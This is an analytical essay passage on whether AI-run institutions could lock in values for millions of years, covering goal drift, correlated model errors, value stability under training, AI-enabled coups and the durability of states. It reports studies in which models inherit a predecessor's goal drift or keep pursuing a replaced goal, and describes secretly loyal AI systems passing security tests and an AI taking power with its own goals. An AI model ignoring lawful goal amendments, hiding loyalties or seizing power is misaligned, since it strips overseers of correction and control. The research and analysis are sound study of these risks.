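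Even a separate file would have to express the goals in concepts, and concepts change as people learn. Biologists long counted one species of giraffe, and many now count four. An institution with the goal of preserving every species would then have to save three more, although its instructions had not changed. An institution with the goal of protecting every person could face harder questions, such as whether two copies of an upload are one person or two, and whether someone dies when they merge. It could ask a stored founder, but the founder would first have to learn what merging is, and the answer might depend on who explained it.

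An institution's goals can drift without any malfunction. Each step may be a correct response to new information, and the founders might have approved of every one. A check that flagged all changes would therefore stop the institution from learning. To flag only the bad changes, the check would need its own standard of what the founders meant.

### Going back to the original

The simplest remedy is to restart each AI worker regularly from its original version. Suppose a worker has a 1 per cent chance of drifting for each year of experience. After 1,000 years it will almost certainly have drifted, but with a restart every year the risk never rises above 1 per cent. However, each restart also erases the worker's expertise. If a new copy needs three months to learn the job, yearly restarts use a quarter of all working time. Restarting every ten years uses only 2.5 per cent, but the risk reaches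 almost 10 per cent by the end of each term.

Alternatively, the workers could keep learning while freshly loaded copies of the original system supervised their important decisions. A supervisor that has existed for an hour has had little time to drift. But everything it knows about the past million years comes from others, and much of that would come from the workers whose decisions it is checking.

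Experiments on language models give some idea of how serious goal drift is. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave AI agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents tended to drift more when the task was long and the pressure strong, partly because they increasingly continued patterns in the earlier text. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the study's stock-trading simulation with newer models. The models had to maximise a fund's profits while they received news and messages urging them to favour low emissions. The newer models did not drift over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, but the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did.

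The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record and had them take over from it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when tested on their own, continued its drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it reasoned at length first, usually recognised the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. A fresh copy may therefore inherit drift just by reading its predecessor's record.

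Each setting had only ten runs, the models date from 2025, and nobody asked them to look for drift, which would be a supervisor's main task. The effect also varied widely between the trading simulation and a second one set in an emergency room. Even so, an institution that relied on fresh supervisors would want to keep records that its workers could not rewrite, and to brief the supervisors from several sources.

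Some models had the opposite problem and kept pursuing a goal after it had been replaced. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed their instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. If an institution staffed by such models lawfully amended its goals, its staff might ignore the amendments.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

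If one supervisor might be misled, the institution could ask several and act only when most of them agree. It could brief each one through different advisers, or ask them the same question under many different conditions. Five supervisors who each had an independent 1 per cent chance of error would be as reliable as the five copies in the archive.

It is much harder to get independent errors from minds than from hard drives, because copies of one mind share all its blind spots. Minds of different designs should share fewer, but their goals would probably also differ slightly, and the institution would have to decide which version was right.

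Today's language models share many mistakes even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports.

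Choosing panel members from different companies would not help much. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised models' agreement on errors by only about two percentage points on these questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge the output of other models, finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one.

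As a result, a panel can perform worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so a correct answer lost the vote on about 14 per cent of questions.

An institution could also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to choose thresholds when wrongly accepting something does more or less harm than wrongly rejecting it. Near-unanimity seems sensible for changes to an institution's goals, because a bad change might be permanent, while supporters of a good change that was rejected could try again. But this would block many improvements, and it would not stop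 a bad change if everyone were fooled into supporting it.

These studies mostly cover factual questions and judgements of text quality. Nobody knows whether minds designed to preserve a founder's values would share errors to the same extent. They might share even more, since the institution would be trying to make them agree about values.

### Dangerous questions

Wei Dai gave a hypothetical example of such an argument. A civilisation has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument for a new kind of artificial mind that feels twice as much pleasure for the same resources. The argument seems convincing only because all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw in their reasoning, and the new minds maximise something else. Every panel approves the change, even though every copy of the goal is intact.

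Finnveden and colleagues mention an extreme precaution: preventing all reasoning that could plausibly lead to value drift, which would halt progress in philosophy. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably recognises such reasoning. Finnveden replied that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything that resembled ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

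Dai also questioned whether a civilisation can stop philosophy without stopping technology, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. A civilisation could try to avoid such questions by committing to one design for a happy mind instead of the general goal of pleasure. It would then be stuck with that design even if it was flawed from the start, and a bad argument about how to produce more of these minds could still mislead it.

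His broader complaint was about the value that could be lost by fixing a goal. Jess Riedel, who co-wrote the paper, reminded him that it mostly argues only for feasibility. Dai replied that it might make more sense to ask about the expected loss. If the only way to fix a goal throws away 99 per cent of what the universe could be worth, that matters more than the fact that it is possible. Anyone deciding whether to expect such institutions needs an estimate of the loss, and neither the paper nor Dai offered one.

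Finnveden broadly accepted the gap Dai had found. He wrote that it remains open how reliably civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values will do so, and that the paper shows only that they could remove the other sources of instability. His best guess was that a competent civilisation that aimed to get things right would probably succeed, at least on questions with a well-defined answer. He was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views. People with such attachments also have the most obvious motive to build an institution that cannot change its goals, which weakens the hope that a fixed order would also be a wise one.

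### How much alignment the argument needs

The institution can use these remedies only if its staff want to carry them out. Someone has to build AI systems that pursue the founders' goals, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. Michael Plant, a philosopher who commented on the paper, saw a tension between its concerns and more common ones about AI. Finnveden and colleagues worry that alignment will succeed and that restarting systems will keep them loyal, while people who worry about AI often say that alignment will fail and that nobody will be able to switch a dangerous system off.

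Finnveden replied that most pessimists doubt whether people will solve alignment in time, not whether it can be solved. He quoted Yudkowsky, who thinks that with a textbook from 100 years in the future "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". The paper says its authors "suspect" that an adequate solution is possible with enough time and effort, but not that it will arrive before someone builds a dangerous system.

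An institution that already dominated the world could make do with a limited solution, because it would have no rivals to keep up with. It could test each design for decades and accept one that was slow and expensive. It could also emulate the brain of someone whose loyalty it had observed for a lifetime. An institution with strong competitors would find such precautions much harder to take, because checking for goal drift would slow its growth, just as spending on welfare does in the race to settle space.

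A failure of alignment would probably affect whose goals last more than whether any do. An AI system that took power with its own goals, rather than the founders', could still store backups, correct errors and restart its subordinates as the founders would have. It would also have a strong reason to learn how to build loyal successors, and perhaps millions of years to do so. Drift would be unavoidable only if nobody, including the AI systems themselves, ever learned to make a mind with predictable goals.

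### How stable the values of current models are

No current language model has kept a goal for even a year of continuous work, but researchers can test how easily training changes a model's values. Developers typically train a model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that the first stage sets a model's values early and the second changes them very little. Different sets of examples produced different values, even though their compilers mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions. An institution's founders could therefore pass on values they never meant to include, and later training might not reveal or remove them.

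Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. They trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on different mixtures of these answers. The versions' rates of agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. The researchers then tried to bring each version back to an even balance.

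A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture restored the balance in all eleven models. With an even mixture, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, left the models close to where they had started. Moving a strongly partisan model back to the middle with this method took a clear majority of answers from the other side. For some of the eleven models, training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mixture. Whether a model's values count as stable therefore depends on the method used to change them. An institution would have to control who can retrain its systems, because even strong resistance to one method would not make up for losing that control.

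Two models can also give the same answers today and respond very differently to pressure. All the models in the next table ended up favouring Democratic answers after two stages of training, but they favoured different sides after the first. The figures are the average shares of their Democratic answers that switched to Republican ones:

| Preference after the first stage | Told to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer | Effect of the last stage weakened | Trained further on Republican answers |
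|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| **Democratic** | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| **Republican** | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models in the last row almost never changed their answers when instructed to, but most of their answers reverted when the researchers partly undid the last stage of training. An inspector who only asked questions would have rated these models the most stable. To check for drift, an institution would need to know how its systems acquired their values as well as how they answer now.

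These results come from small models and concern survey answers, which are very different from the goals of an agent that plans and acts. The training was also deliberate, whereas drift in an institution might build up from ordinary work. But training on ordinary work can pass on values too. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer sets of 5,000 questions about general knowledge, mathematics or the meaning of pronouns, none of which asked for an opinion on the survey topics, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, models trained on one side's answers leaned further toward that side than models trained on the other side's answers. An institution that trained each generation of AI on the work of the last could preserve its values without anyone writing them down. It could also pass a hidden flaw to all its systems, including those it used to inspect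 the others.

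## How a fixed order could arise and how long it could last

An institution that can keep its goals intact still needs enough power to act on them. Someone could seize that power, or people could drift into a fixed order that nobody intended.

### Seizing power with machines

Anyone who stages a coup needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this need, so that a very small group could take over even an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build military robots that are secretly loyal to him, pass every security test and later turn on the government. A few people with sole access to the best AI could also use its skill in hacking, weapons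 design and persuasion to gain power gradually. The paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that any one hidden loyalty would affect fewer of those systems.

The same machines would make the next coup harder. Finnveden and colleagues note that many governments have fallen because their own soldiers or police launched a coup or let one happen. If loyal machines did the work of soldiers and police, rebels would have to defeat the machines.

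The machines could also watch everyone. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, so a round-the-clock AI observer for each person would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If it fell by a factor of ten per decade, each observer would cost less than $100 a year after three decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant government would need to watch everyone. It might only need to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

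### Rulers who stay and subjects who agree

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training an AI to imitate it closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies might still disagree with one another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness, and each would presumably want to be in charge. A ruler might do better with new AI systems designed to pursue his goals.

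A dictator could also design his subjects. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children. A dictator whose subjects sincerely endorsed him would not need surveillance or terror. The same technology could fix a society's values without any dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation takes their place. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it could end that progress without meaning to.

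People might also make their own beliefs and loyalties permanent. A believer could choose to be so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread the practice well beyond extremists. Some of these changes would be self-sustaining, since someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to want to keep obeying him, would have no reason to undo the choice. These changes would matter most in the long run if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

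### Opinion that feeds on itself

Language models learn from what people write and prefer, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can entrench false beliefs that nobody intended to spread.

In their mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures some unknown quantity, with random errors, and also consults a single AI adviser. The adviser forms its view from what all these people believe. Neither side allows for the fact that it is partly hearing its own opinion back, so both count the same evidence many times. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the adviser gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. Confidence that goes from the people to the adviser and back returns multiplied by

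(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually learns the true value. If it is above 1, confidence in old beliefs grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early measurements then outweigh all later ones, and the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Larger groups do not automatically meet the condition, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

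The belief lasts only while trust stays high. If a scandal or a competing adviser reduced the weights until the product was below 1, the old confidence would fade and new measurements would again determine the belief.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents based on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was the same language model summarising what the agents believed. On all four topics, opinion ended up concentrated near one extreme. On one topic, the average moved from near 0.5 to about 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, within 200 rounds. The agents had only each other's opinions to go on, whereas real people also come across new facts.

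Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downward when a newer version replaced an older one, as it should if models trained on more recent human data narrow opinion further. On their main measure it did at all three version changes, though one of these results was ambiguous on other measures. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They do not know why the drops occurred, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

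So far, the loop has been proven to occur only in a simple model, though one year of data may also show it. The loop could still make the other routes easier, because people who nearly all share the same opinions are less likely to object when someone proposes to make those opinions permanent.

### What ended earlier orders

Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of all Egyptian gods except one and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues review why such plans have failed and ask how many of the causes AGI could remove.

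Foreigners are one reason political orders end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies defeated it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without fighting. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but in a group of independent powers, citizens could still compare their lives with those of people abroad, even if no power could conquer another.

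Another cause is succession. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass a few years later. MacAskill cites both queens as rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power for only four years longer if nobody aged. Many rulers lose power before age can remove them. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 were equally likely to end in any given year, however long the emperor had already ruled, and that half ended within ten years.

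How much a ruler gains from not ageing depends on the other dangers he faces. An ageless ruler who depended on human guards and had a 7 per cent chance of losing power each year would last about 14 years on average, so not ageing would add little to his rule. If loyal machines replaced the guards and reduced that chance to 0.1 per cent, he would last about a thousand years on average, and most of that time would come from not ageing.

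New technology has changed values as well as the balance of power. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, and a government that already dominated the world could probably withstand them well before then. But a dominant government that wanted to stay in power, obey its citizens and leave their beliefs alone would have to give up one of these aims if an invention led the citizens to want a different government.

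Loyal machines would greatly reduce the danger of rebellion, but how strong a government looks is a poor guide to the danger that remains. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model a state whose factions can either accept the existing order or rebel and suffer some losses. In the model, a little discontent is usually harmless, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Machines that all shared one goal would not form factions, though machines loyal to different officials might. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about hacking, because an attack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might disable a government that ran everything from one centre.

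### How long states have lasted

History gives some idea of how much these causes matter together. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of empires over more than three millennia fit an exponential distribution, which means an old empire was no more likely to collapse in a given year than a young one. According to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the sample contained 41 empires with an average life of 220 years. Their hazard rate, the probability per year that an arrangement ends given that it has lasted so far, was about 1 in 220, or 0.45 per cent. At that rate, half of all empires fall within 152 years and about 1 per cent last 1,000 years.

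Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion from a larger sample in *The vulnerability of aging states*. The sample covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. Both of their databases showed this pattern, according to a passage quoted on the website Resilience. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense may gradually weaken a state. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on what is already happening inside the society.

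With only 41 cases, Arbesman could easily have missed a rise in risk of this kind. For very long periods the levelling-off matters more, because it allowed a few states to survive for millennia. But it does not necessarily mean that any state became safer with age. Suppose half of all states have a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year and the other half 0.1 per cent. After 500 years, fewer than 1 per cent of the high-risk states remain, compared with 61 per cent of the low-risk ones. The average annual risk among surviving states has fallen from 0.55 to 0.11 per cent, although no state's own risk has changed.

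Size seems to offer a state little protection from collapse. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of Old World farming states in which growing neighbours annexed about 70 per cent of the states. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but all of them collapsed from within as their populations grew and elite positions ran out. They did not last correspondingly longer than smaller states. A world government with human officials might have the same problem. If machines held the official positions, fewer people could hope for one, but people would also have less power to bring the government down.

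*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits one curve of growth, peak and decline to the territories of land, maritime and wartime empires. It suggests that universal constraints may govern how large societies rise and decline. However, a flexible curve that rises and then falls would fit almost any empire that has already collapsed, so the fit is weak evidence that an empire run by machines would have to follow the same curve.

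### The risk a lasting order could afford

If the hazard rate h stays constant, an order's chance of lasting t years is e^(−h·t). For an even chance, h must be ln 2 ÷ t:

| Even chance of lasting | Highest possible hazard rate per year | How many times lower than for Arbesman's empires |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 | 7 |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 6,600 |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion | 6.6 million |
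| 1 trillion years | 7 in 10 trillion | 6.6 billion |

To last a million years, an order must nearly eliminate every cause of collapse, including any that historians have not identified because something else always brought the state down first. Removing most causes would fall far short. Suppose that invasion, succession, new technology and rebellion each accounted for a quarter of the risk to the empires Arbesman studied. If AI eliminated three of them, the average lifespan would rise from 220 to 880 years.

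But the record of empires cannot rule out such an order, because no empire has had officials who never died or soldiers who never disobeyed. Someone might think an AI-run order is 80 per cent likely to be as fragile as an empire and 20 per cent likely to have a hazard rate of one in a billion a year. That person should give it about a 20 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Using the weighted average of the two hazard rates, about 0.36 per cent a year, would wrongly give it almost no chance. Over such long periods, the estimate depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks it is that extreme stability can be achieved.

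### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could reach such a low hazard rate gradually. MacAskill describes a world government that will very probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to make itself likely to survive another 20, then uses those 20 years to do the same for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He does not say how large the risk in each period would be, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose that the first period carries a 10 per cent risk of losing power. The risk could then stay at 10 per cent in every period, shrink in proportion to the number of periods (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on), or halve each time:

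| Risk in each period | Chance of lasting 7 periods (1,270 years) | 20 periods (10 million years) | 37 periods (1.4 trillion years) | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stays at 10%** | 48% | 12% | 2% | 0 |
| **10% divided by the number of the period** | 77% | 69% | 65% | 0 |
| **Halves each time** | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

An order has some chance of lasting for ever only if the risks of all the periods add up to a finite total. If the risk halves from each period to the next, the total is 20 per cent. In the middle row, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that the order would probably outlast the stars we see today.

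Even the top row assumes that the government becomes much safer over time. Because the periods keep getting longer, a steady 10 per cent risk per period means the yearly risk falls from about 1 per cent in the first decade to 2 in 100 million in the twentieth period. The yearly risk would have to fall almost as fast as the government's age grew.

A first-period risk of 10 per cent may also be too optimistic, since Chinese emperors had only an even chance of lasting another decade. If the risk began at 50 per cent and then halved each period, the order would still have a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Most of the danger comes in the first few decades, so opponents would have the best chance of stopping it then.

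Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why a government might begin building a lasting order without planning to rule for ever. If AI makes wars and revolutions happen much faster, leaders may need a far more stable society just to live out their natural lifespans. Building one could involve large one-off expenses, such as enforcing international agreements and checking essential AI systems, but making it much more stable after that might be cheap. A very rich society could also afford this without making anyone poorer. The leaders would not have to decide at the outset which values to preserve. They could secure their position first, then reflect for centuries, becoming steadily less likely to change their minds.

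MacAskill thinks the process could already have begun. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has preserved them, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the country gained a decisive lead in AI and built institutions to enforce those values, their influence could last an extremely long time.

Escape velocity can carry an order through any danger that shrinks with experience, but a danger that the government cannot reduce will eventually end the order. Suppose a disaster has a fixed one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year. It adds only 0.5 per cent to the risk in the twentieth period, which lasts about 5 million years, but 49 per cent in the twenty-seventh, which lasts 670 million years.

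### Whether a stable order is bound to come

If a world has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a solid reason to expect society to stabilise at least some of its features. Holden Karnofsky (2021) argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, whereas even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent.

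If the chance of entering a fixed order is 1 in 10,000 a year, a world that starts without one will take 10,000 years on average to enter one, and there is a 99 per cent chance that it will do so within about 46,000 years. If it can never leave, it will almost certainly end up in a fixed order permanently.

Suppose instead that the order has a 1 in a million chance of ending each year, after which the world is open again. In the long run the share of time the world spends under a stable order is

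entry rate ÷ (entry rate + exit rate) = 0.0001 ÷ 0.000101

or about 99 per cent. But this is not one unbroken spell. Each order lasts a million years on average, with gaps of about 10,000 years, so over a billion years there would be roughly 990 orders. Each might have different values. An observer could confidently predict that the world would be stable at most times, but not what it would be like. The argument therefore supports lasting influence for today's decisions only if exits are extremely rare, or if each order tends to bring back the values of the one before.

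The yearly chance of entering a stable order might also fall over time. If it started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every century, the total chance of ever entering one would be only about 1.4 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world in which every stable state had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised in a minimal sense. That is true under their definition, but such a world would remain reliably open to change, so it would be very different from one that nobody could change.

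Extinction is also a stable state, and the only one that is certainly irreversible for those who enter it. By the same reasoning, if even a tiny fixed yearly risk of extinction remained for ever, extinction would eventually happen. For an order to have a chance of lasting for ever, that yearly risk, like the risk of losing power, would have to keep falling fast enough that it did not add up to near certainty over time.

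### Aliens, physics and exhausted resources

Natural disasters could end a fixed order even if everyone in it stayed loyal. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That is one in a million a year, slightly too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. But the main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is that dust would block the sun for several years and kill plants. An AI civilisation with nuclear power or enough stored energy could survive this, and diseases would not affect its machines.

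Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stop changing. That would not work for much longer periods, because the ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years and will probably swallow it in seven to eight billion. A civilisation that wants to survive beyond that must first develop the technology to leave the Earth or alter these events.

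Settling space would make it almost impossible for a disaster in one place to destroy an order, but the order would be harder to hold together. Settlers in distant galaxies could not consult each other, so each group would need its own copy of the original values, which digital error correction could preserve. If two groups met again and disagreed about how to apply those values, they could use a procedure for resolving disputes that they had agreed on before separating.

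Aliens are the most likely force to upset an order that had survived everything else, because even a government without rivals on Earth might meet a stronger civilisation. The best models known to Finnveden and colleagues predict that the first sighting is billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. If settled territory is easy to defend, contact might change little; otherwise, nobody can say what would happen. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach, and a power that controlled those would never meet an outsider again.

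The universe is only about 14 billion years old, and people have studied it scientifically for only a few centuries, so an unknown natural event could end any order within a trillion years. Even without one, any order would eventually end, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy will run out. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues judge it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent. They know of no credible argument that total stability is impossible, but they also have none that rules out every source of drift.

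### If competition never ends

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that this could be the most important century. He calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He expects technology to weaken most sources of change. Elected governments, for example, keep changing things in the hope of improving people's lives, and they may have less reason to do so once little remains to improve. In an extreme case, a ruler could put digital people in a virtual world that reset itself whenever some important feature changed.

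War and rivalry between societies are different, because better technology helps attackers as well as defenders. Governments of digital people could still attack each other, or bargain under the threat of attack. Karnofsky attributes this objection to Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He answers that competition might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the powers agreed on a division of the galaxy, or if settlements proved easy to defend, but he does not claim any of these will happen.

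Hanson has also doubted that a fast society could stay stable even for what humans would consider a short time. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted by Finnveden and colleagues, he finds it hard to offer much assurance that an em civilisation would remain stable over tens of thousands of em years. At 1,000 times human speed, those years would pass in a few decades, and an order that lasted a million calendar years would have to survive a billion years of its members' experience.

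Even endless competition could lead to lock-in. Karnofsky thinks it might fill the galaxy with minds that, much like Hanson's ems, did little except work and acquire resources. Governments could rise and fall forever in such a world, but an observer could predict its main features from the start, so its arrival would be a form of lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition.

Karnofsky contrasts this with a world that stays free and unpredictable. He suspects such a world might need deliberate protection, both from governments that want to lock in their own values and from competition that rewards only the most aggressive. Someone would have to enforce those protections against every power that stood to gain by breaking them.

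## The case for and against central coordination

An enforcer that could protect an open world from its strongest members would itself have to be very powerful. Bostrom accepts this because he thinks independent powers may have no other way to stop arms races, wasteful races into space, and selection for lives nobody would want.

### What only a singleton might do

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* suggested changing which types of mind grow fastest, for instance by taxing those that only expand and supporting those that live worthwhile lives. If expanders grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, an annual tax of 1 per cent on their wealth cancels the advantage, but every territory has to collect it. If one territory populated by expanders owns 1 per cent of the world's resources and refuses, its share reaches half after about 460 years. The others can prevent this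 only by forcing it to comply, which is why Bostrom thought the remedy might require a singleton.

In 2019 he added an argument about weapons, the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would use a terrible weapon even if it killed them too.

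His best-known example is "easy nukes", an imaginary world where anyone can make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Suppose that 1,000 groups could build such a weapon and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. The world would then face an attack about once a decade. If a single attack would end civilisation, the authorities would have to stop all but about seven in every million attempts to give it an even chance of lasting a million years. Bostrom sketched a system of worldwide surveillance, with cameras and microphones on every person, to show what such prevention might involve, but he did not recommend building it now.

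Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and an invention that makes attack easier may also suggest a defence. Rivals have also sometimes controlled dangerous weapons without a common government. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. This worked in large part because enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide, an advantage that would disappear if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

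A treaty among separate countries would count as a singleton if they could enforce it against any challenger, so a singleton that dealt with these dangers need not be a world government. The treaty would have to settle only the few questions on which peace depends, such as who may build certain weapons or claim new territory. It could leave schools, religion and most laws to its members. Several objections to a singleton apply much more strongly to a world state than to such a treaty.

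### How a guardian could go wrong

Caplan's 2008 history of totalitarian states led him to fear world government more than most of the dangers it is meant to prevent. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours to unsettle it, and technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never fell, and raise it to 25 per cent if only one country were left.

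He admitted that these were guesses. If they are right, uniting the world under a singleton would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile for someone who considers lasting totalitarianism as bad as extinction. A narrow treaty might be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction, because its members would remain separate countries that people could compare and move between. This holds only while the treaty's enforcers do not exceed their authority.

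Hanson worries more about mistakes than malice. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To reach the age of 83, this person needs about a thousand safe moods in a row. A world government would similarly have to avoid ruinous policies for as long as it existed. If there are separate societies, one can ruin itself while the others carry on and learn from its failure. More recently, Hanson has argued that the world's cultures are already too similar for this to work well.

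His argument is in tension with the case for restraining selection. Competition between societies eliminates bad policies, but it can also eliminate good values that put a society at a disadvantage. A singleton would lose both effects unless it deliberately let its members experiment.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney considers anarchy and concentrated power equally serious threats to security. He argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that nuclear weapons had made it too dangerous for states to have no authority above them, but that a world state strong enough to replace anarchy could oppress everyone. He proposes instead mutual restraints that prevent any member, or the centre, from gaining control. His model is the early United States, whose founders wanted to avoid both war between the states and a central despot.

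Whoever escaped such restraints could gain an immense amount. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) cites a 2019 explanation by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of why the company had limited its investors' profits. He said it could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. People who believe this have a strong reason to fight over control of the company, whatever its stated purpose.

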